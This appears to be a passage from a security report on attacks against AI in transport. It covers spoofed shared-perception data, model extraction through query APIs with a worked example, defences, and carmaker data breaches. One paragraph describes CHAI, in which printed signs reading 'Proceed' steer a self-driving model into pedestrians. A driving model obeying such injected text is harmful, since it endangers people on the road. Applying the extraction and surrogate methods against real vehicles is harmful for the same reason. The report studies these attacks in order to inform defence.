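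### Smaller changes that are harder to detect (2025–2026)

*From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (Zhang, Zhang and Mao, 2026) describes two later attacks, both from 2025, that tried to avoid such checks. One, called SOMBRA, removes objects by exploiting how a model decides which vehicle's data to favour. The other places errors in the victim's blind spots, where the victim cannot check them. But blind spots tend to be far away, and in a typical example the nearest error was more than 20 metres from the car, too far to affect its driving much.

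The 2026 attack shifts the apparent position of a real, nearby car by up to half a metre in each scan. The false position still overlaps the true one, so comparing free and occupied areas reveals little inconsistency. But the victim's tracking and prediction models use several scans, so small shifts in the same direction can look like the start of a lane change and cause the victim to brake. Shifts in the opposite direction can make an obstacle seem to be outside the lane.

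Zhang and colleagues tested this in the CARLA simulator with a complete modular driving system. The victim car braked on a clear road in 9 of 12 cases and lost 11.7 km/h on average. It braked late in 4 of 10 cases where a stopped vehicle was partly in the lane. In the worst case, it continued at 22 km/h until it was 0.1 seconds from impact.

Their tests on recorded scenes suggest that the attack may be harder on real roads. The other vehicle's predicted path came within three metres of the victim, close enough to trigger emergency braking, in 19% to 50% of cases in simulated recordings, but in only 7% to 11% of cases in recordings from real vehicles. The researchers used open-source academic systems and did not test end-to-end driving models. The attack also needs a suitable vehicle near the victim.

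Existing defences detected at most about 13% of these attacks. The researchers' defence examines the shared data around each object that could affect the car's next decision, instead of averaging over the whole scene. When set to allow 5% false positives, it detected 58% to 84% of attacks in the simulated recordings but only about half in the real ones. At ten scans a second, that rate would mean a false alarm every two seconds for each object checked. To reduce the number of checks, the system first looks for objects on which the shared data and the car's own sensors disagree.

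### What a signature proves

V2X systems normally require senders to sign their messages. Cars that meet by chance cannot all share one secret key, so they use a pair of keys. The sender signs with a private key, and anyone can check the result with the matching public key:

**signature = Sign(private key, message)**

**accept if Verify(public key, message, signature) is true**

A certificate from a trusted authority links the public key to an approved participant. The US Department of Transportation planned such a certificate system for connected vehicles, and Chen and colleagues assumed in their tests that it worked perfectly.

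A valid signature shows that the message came from someone with the private key and that nobody has altered it since. Checking signatures therefore stops outsiders who have no certificate or who change a message in transit. It cannot show whether a car is really at the position it reports, because the calculation uses only the message and the keys, so a dishonest participant can validly sign a false position. Chen and colleagues note that the attacker would not need to alter the transmitter, since sending it false speed data over the CAN bus would produce a validly signed false report.

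A signature helps to trace a false report once someone has detected it. The authority can then revoke the certificate, but by then a car may already have braked in response to the report.

Secure hardware could go further by signing only data that an approved program produced. Zhang and colleagues (2023) call such hardware difficult to deploy and vulnerable to side-channel attacks, and the 2026 paper adds that the hardware's checks take too long for real-time messages. The hardware would also accept false data from a manipulated sensor.

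### Talking crossings in California and Denver (2025–2026)

Real attackers have used much simpler methods. In April 2025, someone replaced the recorded messages at pedestrian crossings in Silicon Valley with recordings imitating the voices of Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg. SoylentNews' *The Dumbest Hack of the Year Exposed a Very Real Problem*, a repost of a WIRED investigation, reports that about 20 intersections were affected. The authorities suspect that the attacker used default passwords to upload the recordings wirelessly.

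AI was probably used only to make the voices. The Independent's *Hackers replaced crosswalks messages with Elon Musk’s voice due to ‘weak password’* describes the voices as apparently AI-generated. The crossing buttons play stored recordings, so the attacker had no model to deceive. Palo Alto found 12 affected intersections and said the signals otherwise worked normally.

The attack still had practical consequences, because blind and partially sighted people rely on these messages to cross safely. Palo Alto switched off the sound at the affected crossings. California's transport department deactivated the buttons on its own crossings and put them on a timer, according to TRT World's *California crosswalks roast Silicon Valley tech bros with fake Musk, Zuckerberg voices*.

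The police never identified the attacker. The buttons did not record who uploaded a message, and surveillance footage did not help. Redwood City's contract required its maintenance company to use "reasonable diligence" but did not cover passwords or digital security.

Similar attacks followed in Seattle and, in March 2026, in Denver, where two crossings played messages against President Trump. Denver's transport department told Colorado Politics that the buttons were new, still in their bags and not yet meant to be working (*Hacked crosswalks in Denver sound anti-Trump messages*, 2026). But they had recently received power and still had the default password. The article mentions a robotic voice but no use of AI.

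### Securing the equipment

Ghena and colleagues judged that changing default passwords was the simplest step with the greatest effect. Denver's experience suggests that installers should do this before they connect the power. But users of the Michigan controllers could not change one of the passwords, and the configuration software for some of the radios worked only with the factory settings. Cities can address both problems in their contracts, and Edward Fok, a former cybersecurity official at the US Federal Highway Administration, has urged them to include security requirements. Cities could also require devices to log every change, which the crossing buttons did not do.

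Encrypted radio links keep outsiders from reading commands or joining the network. Ghena and colleagues recommend a different key for each pair of radios, so that one stolen key does not expose the other links. They also advise engineers to assume that an attacker will get in anyway, so each controller should verify who sent a command, and the network should block traffic that the signals do not need.

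These measures do little against an attacker who opens the cabinet. The attacker could then remove the conflict monitor and show green in every direction. Strong locks and door alarms make this slower and more likely to attract attention, but locks give little protection if the same key opens every cabinet in a city.

An independent monitor limits the damage when other defences fail, but it can enforce only fixed rules. I-SIG's hardware enforces minimum and maximum green times, yet false reports in the simulations caused long delays within those limits. A monitor can detect an unsafe combination of lights, but it cannot detect when a permitted plan is based on false reports of cars.

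### Checking one source against another

Detecting invented cars requires evidence that the attacker does not control. Chen and colleagues recommend checking vehicle reports against sensors run by the road agency. If a car reports being at the end of a long queue, a detector in the road could show that the lane is empty. They also recommend faster roadside computers, which could plan further ahead, and more robust algorithms for the decades in which many cars will have no transmitter.

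Cross-checking reports works only if the sources are independent. An attacker could use a buried detector with an unprotected radio link, like the one Cerrudo attacked, to confirm a false report. An attacker who controls two vehicles could also make each support the other's claims, so counting how many participants agree is not enough when few vehicles are outside the attacker's control.

Shared data is most useful where a car's own sensors cannot see. A car that ignored every object it could not confirm would be harder to deceive, but it would lose warnings such as one about a cyclist behind a lorry. Other honest vehicles can cover some of the area the car cannot see. In the 2023 simulations, their maps covered 99.9% of the area within 10 metres of the victim and 95.6% within 30 metres. However, those scenarios always included several connected vehicles, and on a quiet road the attacker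 might be the only other participant.

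## 2016 to the present: copying a model from its answers

Most attackers, unlike participants in collaborative perception, have no copy of the model they want to deceive. They can use model extraction to rebuild its parameters or behaviour from its answers.

The first targets were online prediction services, not vehicles. By 2016 Amazon, Google, BigML and others let customers upload data, train a model on it and send the model new inputs over the internet. Google and BigML also let a model's owner charge other users for each query. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) showed that a paying user could rebuild such a model from a modest number of answers and use the copy for free.

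### Solving for the parameters

The easiest model to copy is a logistic regression, which multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and converts the sum into a probability. Suppose, as an invented example, that a braking classifier has two inputs. x1 is the distance to the vehicle ahead in metres, and x2 is the speed at which the car is closing on it in metres per second. The classifier returns p, the probability that the car should brake:

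**logit(p) = w1·x1 + w2·x2 + b**

Here logit(p) is the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), which turns the probability back into the original sum. The attacker chooses x1 and x2 and receives p, so every answer gives an equation in the three unknowns w1, w2 and b. Three queries are enough:

| x1 | x2 | p | logit(p) | Equation | Solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.731 | 1 | b = 1 | b = 1 |
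| 10 | 0 | 0.269 | −1 | 10·w1 + 1 = −1 | w1 = −0.2 |
| 0 | 2 | 0.881 | 2 | 2·w2 + 1 = 2 | w2 = 0.5 |

The attacker now has the whole model and needs no further queries. If the car brakes whenever p is above 0.5, the attacker can calculate that, at a closing speed of 10 metres per second, it will brake when it is within 30 metres of the vehicle ahead.

A model with d inputs has d weights plus b, so copying it takes d + 1 queries. Tramèr and colleagues needed 41 queries on average, and at most 113, for the two-class models they tested. Their copies gave the same label as the original on every input they tried. The number of queries does not depend on how much data the owner used for training, so a model that cost a lot to train may still take few queries to copy.

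The researchers used 650 queries to copy a model that recognised handwritten digits on Amazon's service, which took 70 seconds and cost about seven cents. They had trained the target models in their own accounts, so these tests used real services but did not copy anyone else's model.

Decision trees, which classify an input through a series of questions, have no such equation to solve. However, BigML returned a confidence value with each answer, and this value usually differed between the tree's end points. The researchers worked out each question by changing one feature of the input at a time until the confidence value changed. They recovered a tree with 26 end points in 1,150 queries.

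### Rounded answers and bare labels

A service can reveal less by rounding its answers. If the braking classifier rounds to two decimal places, the attacker receives 0.73, 0.27 and 0.88, and the copy brakes within 30.1 metres instead of 30. If it rounds to one decimal place, the attacker receives 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9 and calculates b = 0.85, w1 = −0.17 and w2 = 0.67. That copy brakes within about 45 metres.

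The attacker can make up for the rounding with more queries. The rounded answer switches from 0.7 to 0.6 where the true probability is 0.65, so an attacker who finds that point has an accurate equation again. In tests by Tramèr and colleagues, rounding to four or five decimal places made no difference. Rounding to two or three weakened the attack, but it still worked much better than an attack using labels alone.

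If the classifier returns only "brake" or "don't brake", the attacker has to search for the point where the answer changes. At a closing speed of zero, the model brakes at 0 metres but not at 10. Each query at the midpoint halves the interval, so about ten queries place the change at 5 metres, to within about a centimetre. A similar search at another speed gives a second point, bringing the total to about 25 queries instead of three. The straight line through both points separates the two answers.

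Even then the copy is incomplete. Doubling w1, w2 and b would change the probabilities but leave every label the same, so an attacker can learn from the labels when the model brakes but not the probabilities it computes. A copy that reproduces only the labels is still enough for some purposes.

On the two-class models in the study, the label-only attack took about 2,050 queries on average, 50 times as many as solving the equations took. At 2016 prices, this only raised the cost from less than ten cents to about a dollar.

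### Training a surrogate

A neural network has far more parameters, and its equations usually have no direct solution. The attacker can instead train a surrogate model to give the same answers, by repeating four steps:

1. Query the target with a set of inputs.
2. Label each input with the target's answer.
3. Train the surrogate on the labelled inputs.
4. Choose new inputs that should reveal more about the target, and return to the first step.

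The choice of new inputs matters because nobody can query every possible image. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, used the surrogate itself to choose them:

**new input = x + λ · sign(∂F(x)/∂x)**

Here x is an image already in the set, and F(x) is the surrogate's score for the label that the target gave x. The derivative measures how that score responds to each pixel, and λ is the size of the step. The formula shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the score, so the new images lie along the directions in which the surrogate's answer changes fastest. The target's labels for these images then correct the surrogate where it is wrong.

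The researchers also tried random noise, but the surrogates learned nothing useful from it, probably because noise does not resemble real inputs. Later attacks solved this by training a second network, called a generator, to turn noise into informative queries. *FlowGuard* (2026) describes two such methods, MAZE and DisGUIDE, which need none of the original training data.

Papernot and colleagues tested their method on MetaMind, an online service that trained a digit classifier for them without revealing its design. The service returned only labels. They began with 100 digits drawn on a laptop trackpad and ended with 6,400 labelled images. The surrogate trained on these images classified only 67% of test digits correctly, compared with about 95% for the target, yet the target misclassified 78.72% of the adversarial examples they computed from it. The figure was 84.24% for a surrogate that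 started from 150 standard test images. The target misclassified only about 5% of unaltered digits, so the attack caused nearly all of these errors.

The target and surrogate models share weaknesses because they divide up the possible images in similar ways. The attack also got past some defences meant to make adversarial examples harder to compute, because the attacker computed the examples on a surrogate without those defences.

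They also attacked a traffic-sign classifier trained on German photographs of 43 kinds of sign. They started with 500 or 1,000 images and doubled the set in each of six rounds, which implies 32,000 or 64,000 labelled images. Their surrogates were 60% to 71% accurate, and the target misread 64% to 69% of the altered images. This test is the most relevant to vehicles, but the researchers built the target themselves and altered image files rather than physical road signs.

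The least accurate traffic-sign surrogate worked as well as the others or better. The researchers concluded that a surrogate's accuracy was not strongly linked to transfer, the success of an adversarial example on another model, but their comparison of nine surrogate designs for digits suggests that it is. Transfer in that comparison ranged from 43% to 76%, and the more accurate surrogates generally did better. An attacker can therefore succeed with a poor surrogate, but improving it is usually worthwhile.

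An attacker can also save queries by generating new images from only a random sample of the existing ones in later rounds. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) reports that attacks using this method and 800 queries achieved misclassification rates of 96.19% against a classifier hosted by Amazon and 88.94% against one hosted by Google.

### Accuracy, fidelity and exact recovery

Researchers judge a copy by what the attacker wants from it. Two measures are common:

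**accuracy = share of inputs on which the copy gives the correct answer**

**fidelity = share of inputs on which the copy gives the target's answer**

Suppose a target model misreads 5 of 100 road signs. A copy that reads those five correctly but misreads five others is also 95% accurate, but its fidelity is only 90% because it disagrees with the target on ten signs. A copy that makes exactly the target's five mistakes has the same accuracy and 100% fidelity.

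*High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski et al., 2019) distinguishes theft from reconnaissance. A competitor who steals a model to avoid the cost of developing one needs the copy to be accurate. Fidelity, or how closely the copy reproduces the target's answers, including its mistakes, matters more to an attacker looking for road signs that the target will misread. The paper also shows that a surrogate trained on the target's answers never matches it perfectly, because training involves chance. Even small variations in the order of a graphics processor's calculations can produce a different model.

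Exact recovery means obtaining the target's actual parameters. *SNIFF* (2020), in its summary of that work, explains that this is impossible from answers alone for many neural networks. For example, swapping two neurons in the same layer, along with their connections, reorders the stored parameters but leaves every answer the same. The strictest realistic goal is therefore a functionally equivalent copy, which gives the same answer as the target for every possible input.

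Some researchers have copied networks built from ReLU neurons by solving for their parameters. A ReLU neuron outputs zero until its weighted inputs add up to more than zero, then rises in a straight line. The network's output therefore consists of flat pieces joined at creases. Each crease marks where one neuron switches on, and its position depends on that neuron's weights. An attacker who finds enough points along the creases can calculate the weights, except for differences that do not affect the answers, and then move on to the next layer.

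In 2020 Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov published a version of this attack that needed a manageable number of queries, but its computing time could grow exponentially with the number of neurons. In *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2023), Canales-Martínez, Chávez-Saab and colleagues reduced this to polynomial time, which grows much more slowly. They applied their method to a network with about 1.2 million parameters that sorted small images into ten classes, but they still needed its precise numerical outputs. In *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (2024), Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues recovered nearly one million parameters from a similar network using only the class labels it returned.

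Ito, Miura and Todo have questioned whether the label-only attack really runs in polynomial time, in a paper cited by *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (2026). *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* (2026) concerns attackers who do not know the number and size of the target's layers in advance.

These attacks are still far from working on driving models. The images had 3,072 input values each, whereas a one-megapixel colour frame has about three million. Cars also combine several cameras and often use other types of network.

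The main experiments used the following numbers of queries:

| Experiment | Target | Answers | Queries | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tramèr and colleagues | Two-class logistic regression | Probabilities | 41 on average | Same label on all tested inputs |
| Tramèr and colleagues | Two-class logistic regression | Labels | 827 on average | Over 99% fidelity |
| Tramèr and colleagues | Small neural networks | Probabilities | 5,410 on average | Over 99.9% fidelity |
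| Tramèr and colleagues | Small neural networks | Labels | 108,200 on average | 98% to 99% fidelity |
| Papernot and colleagues | Digit classifier | Labels | About 6,400 | 67% accuracy, 79% transfer |

For the small neural networks, hiding the probabilities meant the attacker had to send 20 times as many queries and got a slightly worse copy. Comparisons between studies are less reliable. *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (2025) treats model stealing and surrogate training for adversarial examples as different tasks, and describes published results as hard to compare because their targets, data and model designs differ.

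### Mobility and routing services

Mobility services are the AI-based transport systems that most closely resemble the targets of 2016. A routing service takes an origin and destination and returns a route and travel time, and a ride-hailing app returns a price. An attacker could collect these answers and train a surrogate model on them.

However, the answers also depend on traffic and demand, which the attacker may not be able to observe. The same trip may cost more an hour later even though the model has not changed. A surrogate trained without these inputs would learn typical prices, which might be enough for a competitor. It would be less useful to someone who wants to predict exactly how the service will react to a false report of congestion.

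Queries to a mobility model can expose people's movements as well as the model. *Secrets Everywhere* (2026) examines attackers who know the first 6, 12 or 24 hours of someone's three-day trajectory and ask a prediction model for the rest. If the model has memorised that person's data, its most likely answer may be the real journey. This attack recovers training data rather than copying the model, but an attacker could use the same interface for either.

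### Copying a model inside a car

A car's perception model usually has no public interface. An attacker can watch how the car moves, but this reveals little about any one model. If the car slows down near a cyclist, the perception model may have detected the cyclist, or the planner may have slowed for a bend. An attacker who trains a copy on these observations is copying the combined behaviour of several models and rules, using inputs that only approximate what the car's sensors recorded.

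An attacker who buys a vehicle has much better access, because they can control what the cameras see and may be able to watch the detected objects on the dashboard display. Making enough queries then becomes a practical problem. At one staged scene a minute, day and night, collecting 10,000 answers would take a week. Showing recorded images to the camera would be faster, but the car may ignore an object that appears only for a moment or that its other sensors do not confirm. The owner could also try to read the model directly out of the driving computer, which might make queries unnecessary.

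Object detectors are harder to copy than models that give an image a single label, because they find each object as well as name it. *MEAOD* (2023) reports an "extraction performance" of over 70% against object detectors with 10,000 queries. The attack had more difficulty with rare categories. In a driving model, these might include unusual vehicles or people in wheelchairs, where mistakes matter a great deal.

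*Play the Imitation Game* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2022) reports the closest experiment on driving software. Its attack, TaskMaster, used black-box access to infer the secret parameters of a car's localisation system. The target was a Kalman filter, which estimates the car's position by combining several sensors and giving more weight to those with lower expected error. The researchers describe the filters as production-grade, but a Kalman filter has a known mathematical form and far fewer parameters than a perception network, so it is a much easier target.

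No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have used queries to copy a driving or mobility model in commercial service. Gupta and Passerone list query-based copying among the threats to vehicle vision but describe no test of it. Zhao, Li and colleagues state in *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) that attackers can reconstruct object-detection and path-planning models through black-box access. They cite, among other work, Knockoff Nets, a general study of copying image models, so the claim is plausible but does not rest on a demonstrated attack on a vehicle.

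### Copying a traffic-signal policy

A traffic signal controlled by reinforcement learning may be easier to observe than a car. Someone beside the junction can count the waiting vehicles and see which lights the policy sets, which gives them approximate inputs and exact outputs. They can collect this data for weeks without querying the model.

*Stealing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models for Fun and Profit* (2020) tested this kind of imitation on Cart-Pole, a standard exercise in which a policy moves a cart to keep a pole upright. When the attacker used the same family of training algorithm as the target, the copy performed as well as the original and behaved very similarly. Copies trained with a different family rarely performed well, so the attacker first had to identify the right one.

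Balancing a pole is much simpler than managing a junction. A signal policy may also use data from neighbouring junctions that an observer cannot see. No one appears to have tested the method on a working traffic signal.

### Whether an attacker needs a copy

Extraction takes time, and an attacker who wants to mislead a vehicle may have easier options, such as computing an adversarial example on a public model and hoping it also fools the vehicle's model. *Beyond Crash* (2026) optimised a patch on one public driving model and tested it on two versions of another. The patch succeeded every time by one measure, and by another it did about as well as when the attacker knew the target's parameters.

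All the models in that test were variants of the same design and used the same type of network to process images. The researchers meant the test to represent an attacker whose copy is slightly out of date because the carmaker has updated the software. The result is convincing for that case, and it implies that a stolen or extracted model may remain useful after an update. It is weaker evidence that an adversarial patch made on a public model would work on a carmaker's own model, which may have a different design and training data.

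Some attacks need no detailed knowledge of the model. The Drive's *Research Shows How Self-Driving AI Can Be Hijacked* describes an attack called CHAI, in which researchers used printed text to give commands to AI systems. A sign reading "Proceed" could direct a self-driving model through a crossing with pedestrians on it. The researchers tested the attack in simulation and with a miniature robotic car. Small changes to the signs' wording and colour determined whether the attack worked, so an attacker would still benefit from having a copy of the model to test signs on.

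Whether an attacker needs a copy of the model also depends on the target. *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) found that almost every published attack on systems combining several sensors required white-box knowledge. An attacker of such a system therefore has a stronger reason to extract or steal the model. The review also notes that many papers do not state their assumptions about the attacker, which makes it hard to judge how likely an attack is.

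Copying a model can also reduce the number of queries a later attack needs. Tramèr and colleagues considered an attacker who wants to reconstruct the faces of all 40 people in a face-recognition model's training data. Attacking the target directly would take about 800,000 queries. Copying the model first took 41,216 queries, and the rest of the work happened offline, where the service could not detect it.

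### From a wrong answer to a wrong manoeuvre

Even a perfect copy of a perception model predicts only that model's output. Simulator tests by Wong and colleagues showed that the rest of the vehicle may override that output. Critics of model-level research therefore argue that attack success rates against a single model are weak evidence of danger on the road.

*Lateral-Direction Localization Attack in High-Level Autonomous Driving* (2023) supports part of this argument. It tested a defence against false position estimates that would make a car drift sideways. The defence compares the estimated position with the lane markings that the camera detects. In simulation, it detected the attack in every run and raised no false alarms.

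But the outcome depended on how the car responded after the alarm. When it kept using the false position while stopping, it came to rest across two lanes or hit the kerb or a barrier. A version that did not rely blindly on that position strayed much less. Detection therefore helps only if the car can stop safely without the suspect component.

Extraction can do harm even though, as critics rightly say, a misread image does not always lead to a crash. Some errors do reach the controls, as those caused by Wong and colleagues' stopping patches did. An attacker with a copy of the perception model can also search offline for the few errors that persist across many frames and make the car brake or turn. Doing this well would also require a realistic simulation of the planner and controller, which the copy does not provide. How the vehicle reacts does not matter to a competitor who only wants to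 avoid development costs.

### Query limits

The simplest defence is to limit how many queries each user can send. A limit of 1,000 a day would stretch a 10,000-query attack to ten days, but an attacker with ten accounts could finish in one. The limit would not affect an attack that needs only 41 queries. It could also inconvenience legitimate customers, such as a delivery company that plans thousands of routes every morning.

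Nobody can yet calculate a safe limit for a complex model. Zhao and colleagues point out that current theory cannot establish how easy a model is to extract under different constraints. Limits can make copying slower and more expensive, but a service should not assume that an attacker who stays below them learns nothing important.

### Coarser and altered outputs

Returning fewer decimal places or only a label has little effect on users who do not need the extra detail. Experiments by Tramèr and colleagues suggest that services should do this routinely, because it can multiply the number of queries an attacker needs by 20 or more. For example, a routing service could round travel times to the nearest minute, and few passengers would notice.

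Output perturbation goes further by altering the probabilities to disrupt the training of a surrogate model. *FlowGuard* lists several such methods. If the most likely label stays the same, the change doesn't affect honest users who need only the label, or attackers who train on labels alone, as Papernot and colleagues did. Altering the labels would hinder those attackers more, but it would also give honest users wrong answers.

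Inside a vehicle, the planner needs the perception model's full output, and the brakes need accurate commands. The carmaker could show less detail on the dashboard display, but an attacker could still see whether the car brakes.

### Detecting suspicious queries

A service can also look for users whose queries do not resemble normal use. PRADA, one of the methods described in *FlowGuard*, measures the distances between a single client's queries and raises an alarm if those distances do not follow a bell curve, as may happen when an attacker generates inputs systematically. Another method, FDINet, examines how queries affect the model's internal values and can identify several accounts working together.

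Both methods need enough queries from each identity before they can detect an attack, so an attacker who spreads queries over many accounts may finish copying the model first. *FlowGuard* proposes a detector that does not depend on identities, but it is meant for models that detect intrusions in energy systems. Queries to a routing service follow different patterns because of rush hours, holidays and sudden road closures, so a transport operator would have to test the detector on its own query data.

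### Watermarks

A watermark may help an owner prove that a model was copied, though it does not prevent copying. The owner trains the model to give unusual responses to a secret set of inputs. If a suspect model gives the same responses, it probably came from the original, since an independently trained model would be unlikely to give them.

*Towards Backdoor-Based Ownership Verification for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) applies this idea to models that control a robot arm. The paper explains that copying is hard to prove from a model's movements because two independently developed models may behave alike when doing the same task. Driving has the same problem, since two cars can both stop smoothly at a red light without sharing a model. The evidence therefore has to come from responses that ordinary driving would not produce.

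The paper also assumes that the infringer obtained the released model and trained it further. An attacker who builds a surrogate from queries starts with a new model, and may never send the secret inputs that would transfer the watermark to it. Evidence that a watermark survives further training therefore does not show that it would survive extraction.

Even a watermark that survived would do little against an attacker who keeps the copy private and uses it only to design a misleading sign. In a vehicle, the watermark would also introduce a risk, because a secret input that triggers an unusual response is technically a backdoor. The carmaker would have to ensure that the trigger could not appear on the road by chance, that nobody could discover it, and that the response would be safe if it did occur.

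## 2017 to the present: data breaches at carmakers and mobility services

An attacker who can copy a driving model from a carmaker's servers does not need to reconstruct it from its outputs. The same servers may also hold recordings, customers' trips and staff passwords, so a breach can help an attacker even if it does not expose the model.

| Data | What it can give an attacker |
|---|---|
| Credentials, such as passwords and access keys | Entry to other systems, possibly including those that send commands or updates to vehicles |
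| Source code and model parameters (weights) | White-box access to the model, and knowledge of the rules that check its output |
| Training recordings | Material for training a surrogate model, and images of people and places |
| Maps | The lanes and signs a car expects, which show where a false position would do most harm |
| Vehicle locations | Where a person lives, works and parks |
| Fault logs | Situations in which the system has already failed |
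| Customer accounts | A way to pose as a passenger or owner |

How long stolen data stays useful depends on what it is. A company can replace a password within minutes of discovering the theft, but a customer cannot easily change her home address. Model parameters fall in between, because a copy may still help an attacker after the carmaker has updated the original.

### How the data gets out

Attackers can intercept data as it travels over wireless or internet connections between a car, a phone and a server, much as researchers recorded CAN messages inside a car. Encryption makes the intercepted data unreadable without the key, so attackers usually look for places where the data is already decrypted or was left unprotected.

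Attackers do not need to intercept data if a wrong setting or a leaked key lets them read a company's files on a rented cloud server. In November 2017, Uber disclosed that intruders had copied the records of 57 million passengers and drivers a year earlier. They had got into a private site where Uber's engineers kept source code, and found credentials there for the company's cloud storage.

Attackers can abuse a web service when a website or app fails to check who is allowed to see the data, even if the storage itself is secure. For example, an owner's app should return only the location of that owner's car. If the server checks that a user has logged in but not that the car belongs to her, she can request the location of other people's cars.

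Insiders already have permission to see the data. *Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (d'Aliberti, Gronberg and Kovba, 2023) distinguishes careless insiders from malicious ones. It cites figures showing that insiders cause 55% of cybersecurity incidents and that 43% of insider incidents are accidental. These figures cover organisations in general, not carmakers specifically.

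The security firm Upstream counted 494 publicly reported incidents in the car and mobility industries in 2025, nearly double the number in 2024, according to TechTime's *Model Poisoning and AI Manipulation* (2026). Data breaches made up 68% of them, and attackers worked remotely in about 92%. Servers and the interfaces that apps use to reach them were the most common point of exposure. The increase may overstate the growth in attacks, because Upstream sells protection against them and a count of public reports also rises when companies disclose more. The remote attacks could include some by insiders, since an employee can copy files over a network.

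### Insider theft at Waymo (2015–2020)

Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project, kept its design files on a password-protected server. It encrypted traffic to and from the server, admitted only users on a regularly audited list, and required them to use special software. On 11 December 2015 Anthony Levandowski, one of its leading engineers, installed that software on his work laptop and downloaded more than 14,000 files.

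The download came to 9.7 gigabytes, including 2 gigabytes from folders on LiDAR, as Judge Alsup found in *Waymo LLC v. Uber Technologies, Inc. et al* (2017). Three days later Levandowski connected a portable storage device to the laptop for about eight hours and then wiped the laptop. He resigned in January 2016. A Google investigator did not discover the downloads until around October, two months after Uber had bought Levandowski's new company for about $680 million and put him in charge of its self-driving cars.

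Alsup concluded that Uber knew, or should have known, that Levandowski had the files. But searches had not found them on Uber's servers, and few of Waymo's 121 claimed trade secrets had turned up in Uber's technology. Alsup made these provisional findings to decide what Uber had to do before the trial. Uber settled for roughly $244 million in February 2018, a few days after the trial began, so no jury decided whether it had used the files (FreightWaves' *Former Uber exec sentenced to 18 months for trade secret theft* covers the background to the suit).

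In a separate criminal case, Levandowski pleaded guilty to one of 33 counts, which concerned an internal progress report rather than the LiDAR designs. He admitted that he took the report to benefit himself and Uber and that the loss could reasonably be put at up to $1.5 million, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, in *Former Uber Executive Sentenced To 18 Months In Jail*. Alsup sentenced him in August 2020, and President Trump pardoned him the following January.

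The dispute was about competition, and nobody accused Levandowski or Uber of planning to attack cars. LiDAR designs might help someone feed the sensor false signals, but that person would still have to build the equipment and get close to a vehicle. The case is better evidence of a weakness in access control. Waymo's precautions kept strangers out, and an investigator later used its records to reconstruct the theft, but nothing stopped an employee from taking thousands of files in a day.

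### The Tesla files (2023)

In May 2023 the German newspaper Handelsblatt reported on 23,000 internal Tesla files (about 100 gigabytes) that informants had given it. *Zu gefährlich für die Straße* ("Too dangerous for the road"; Bender, Dörner et al., 2023) describes lists with the salaries and home addresses of more than 100,000 current and former employees, a report on problems with the Cybertruck, and thousands of customer complaints about driver assistance. The Fraunhofer Institute for Secure Information Technology examined the data and found no sign that it came from outside Tesla's systems or their surroundings.

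Tesla's lawyer suspected that a disgruntled former employee had misused his access as a service technician, and the company later blamed two former employees. It notified 75,735 people, and the South China Morning Post reports that the attorney general of Maine listed the cause as "insider wrongdoing". Axios' *Tesla says insiders leaked employees' data* (2023) reports that the exposed details included Social Security numbers. Handelsblatt told Tesla it did not plan to publish the personal data, and Tesla obtained court orders barring the two men from using or sharing it.

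The complaints are the part most relevant to an attack on a model. They dated from 2015 to March 2022 and included more than 2,400 reports of unintended acceleration and more than 1,500 of braking problems. The braking problems included 139 unwanted emergency stops and 383 cases of "phantom braking" after false collision warnings. Tesla staff had sorted the complaints by fault, with a code number for each. The Los Angeles Times' *Huge Tesla data leak reportedly reveals thousands of safety complaints* (2023) recounts that the files also contained customers' phone numbers, and that dozens of customers confirmed their complaints when reporters contacted them.

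An attacker could search such a list for conditions that make the car brake without cause, but complaints record only what drivers noticed. When a driver writes that the car braked "for no reason", the trigger may have been a bridge, a shadow or a picture on the back of a lorry. To find out which, the attacker would need the matching camera recordings or a car to test each explanation on. The number of complaints is also a poor measure of how often the faults occurred, since Tesla delivered about 2.6 million cars with the software in that period and many drivers may never have complained.

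Unlike the Waymo theft, the leak benefited the public by giving outsiders evidence about the safety of a system in use on public roads. The informant had also gone to a data protection authority. Tighter access controls would have protected the employees' personal details, but they might have kept the complaints from regulators and the public.

### Volkswagen's location records (2024)

In December 2024 Der Spiegel and the Chaos Computer Club, a German association of hackers, reported that Cariad, Volkswagen's software company, had exposed data from about 800,000 electric Volkswagens, Audis, Seats and Skodas. For about 460,000 of them, the data included locations, which often showed where the car was each time the driver switched it off.

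A misconfigured application let outsiders download a copy of its working memory, which contained keys to Cariad's cloud storage. An informant told the journalists and the club, and Cariad closed the gap after the club warned it in November. The journalists were able to link cars to people, including two German politicians. Cariad said that outsiders would have had to bypass several safeguards and combine separate sets of data to do this, and that it had no evidence that anyone else had done so.

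Locations for Volkswagen and Seat cars were accurate to about 10 centimetres, while those for Audi and Skoda cars were accurate only to about 10 kilometres. The more precise data can identify a parking space outside a clinic or an intelligence agency, but the rest usually identifies only a town or part of a city. Cariad had collected the data to study batteries and charging, and the less precise locations would probably have been enough for much of that work.

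Location histories could help with the last stage of an attack on a perception model, because an attacker who has prepared a misleading road sign needs to know where the intended victim will drive. The histories contain no information about how the model reads the sign.

### Subaru's staff website (2025)

Security researchers Sam Curry and Shubham Shah reported in January 2025 that they had taken over an employee's account on the website Subaru used to manage Starlink, its telematics service. The site let visitors reset an employee's password without proving that the account was theirs, and it enforced its second login check only in the visitor's browser. Both flaws were in the web service, and the cars carried out commands that appeared to come from an authorised employee.

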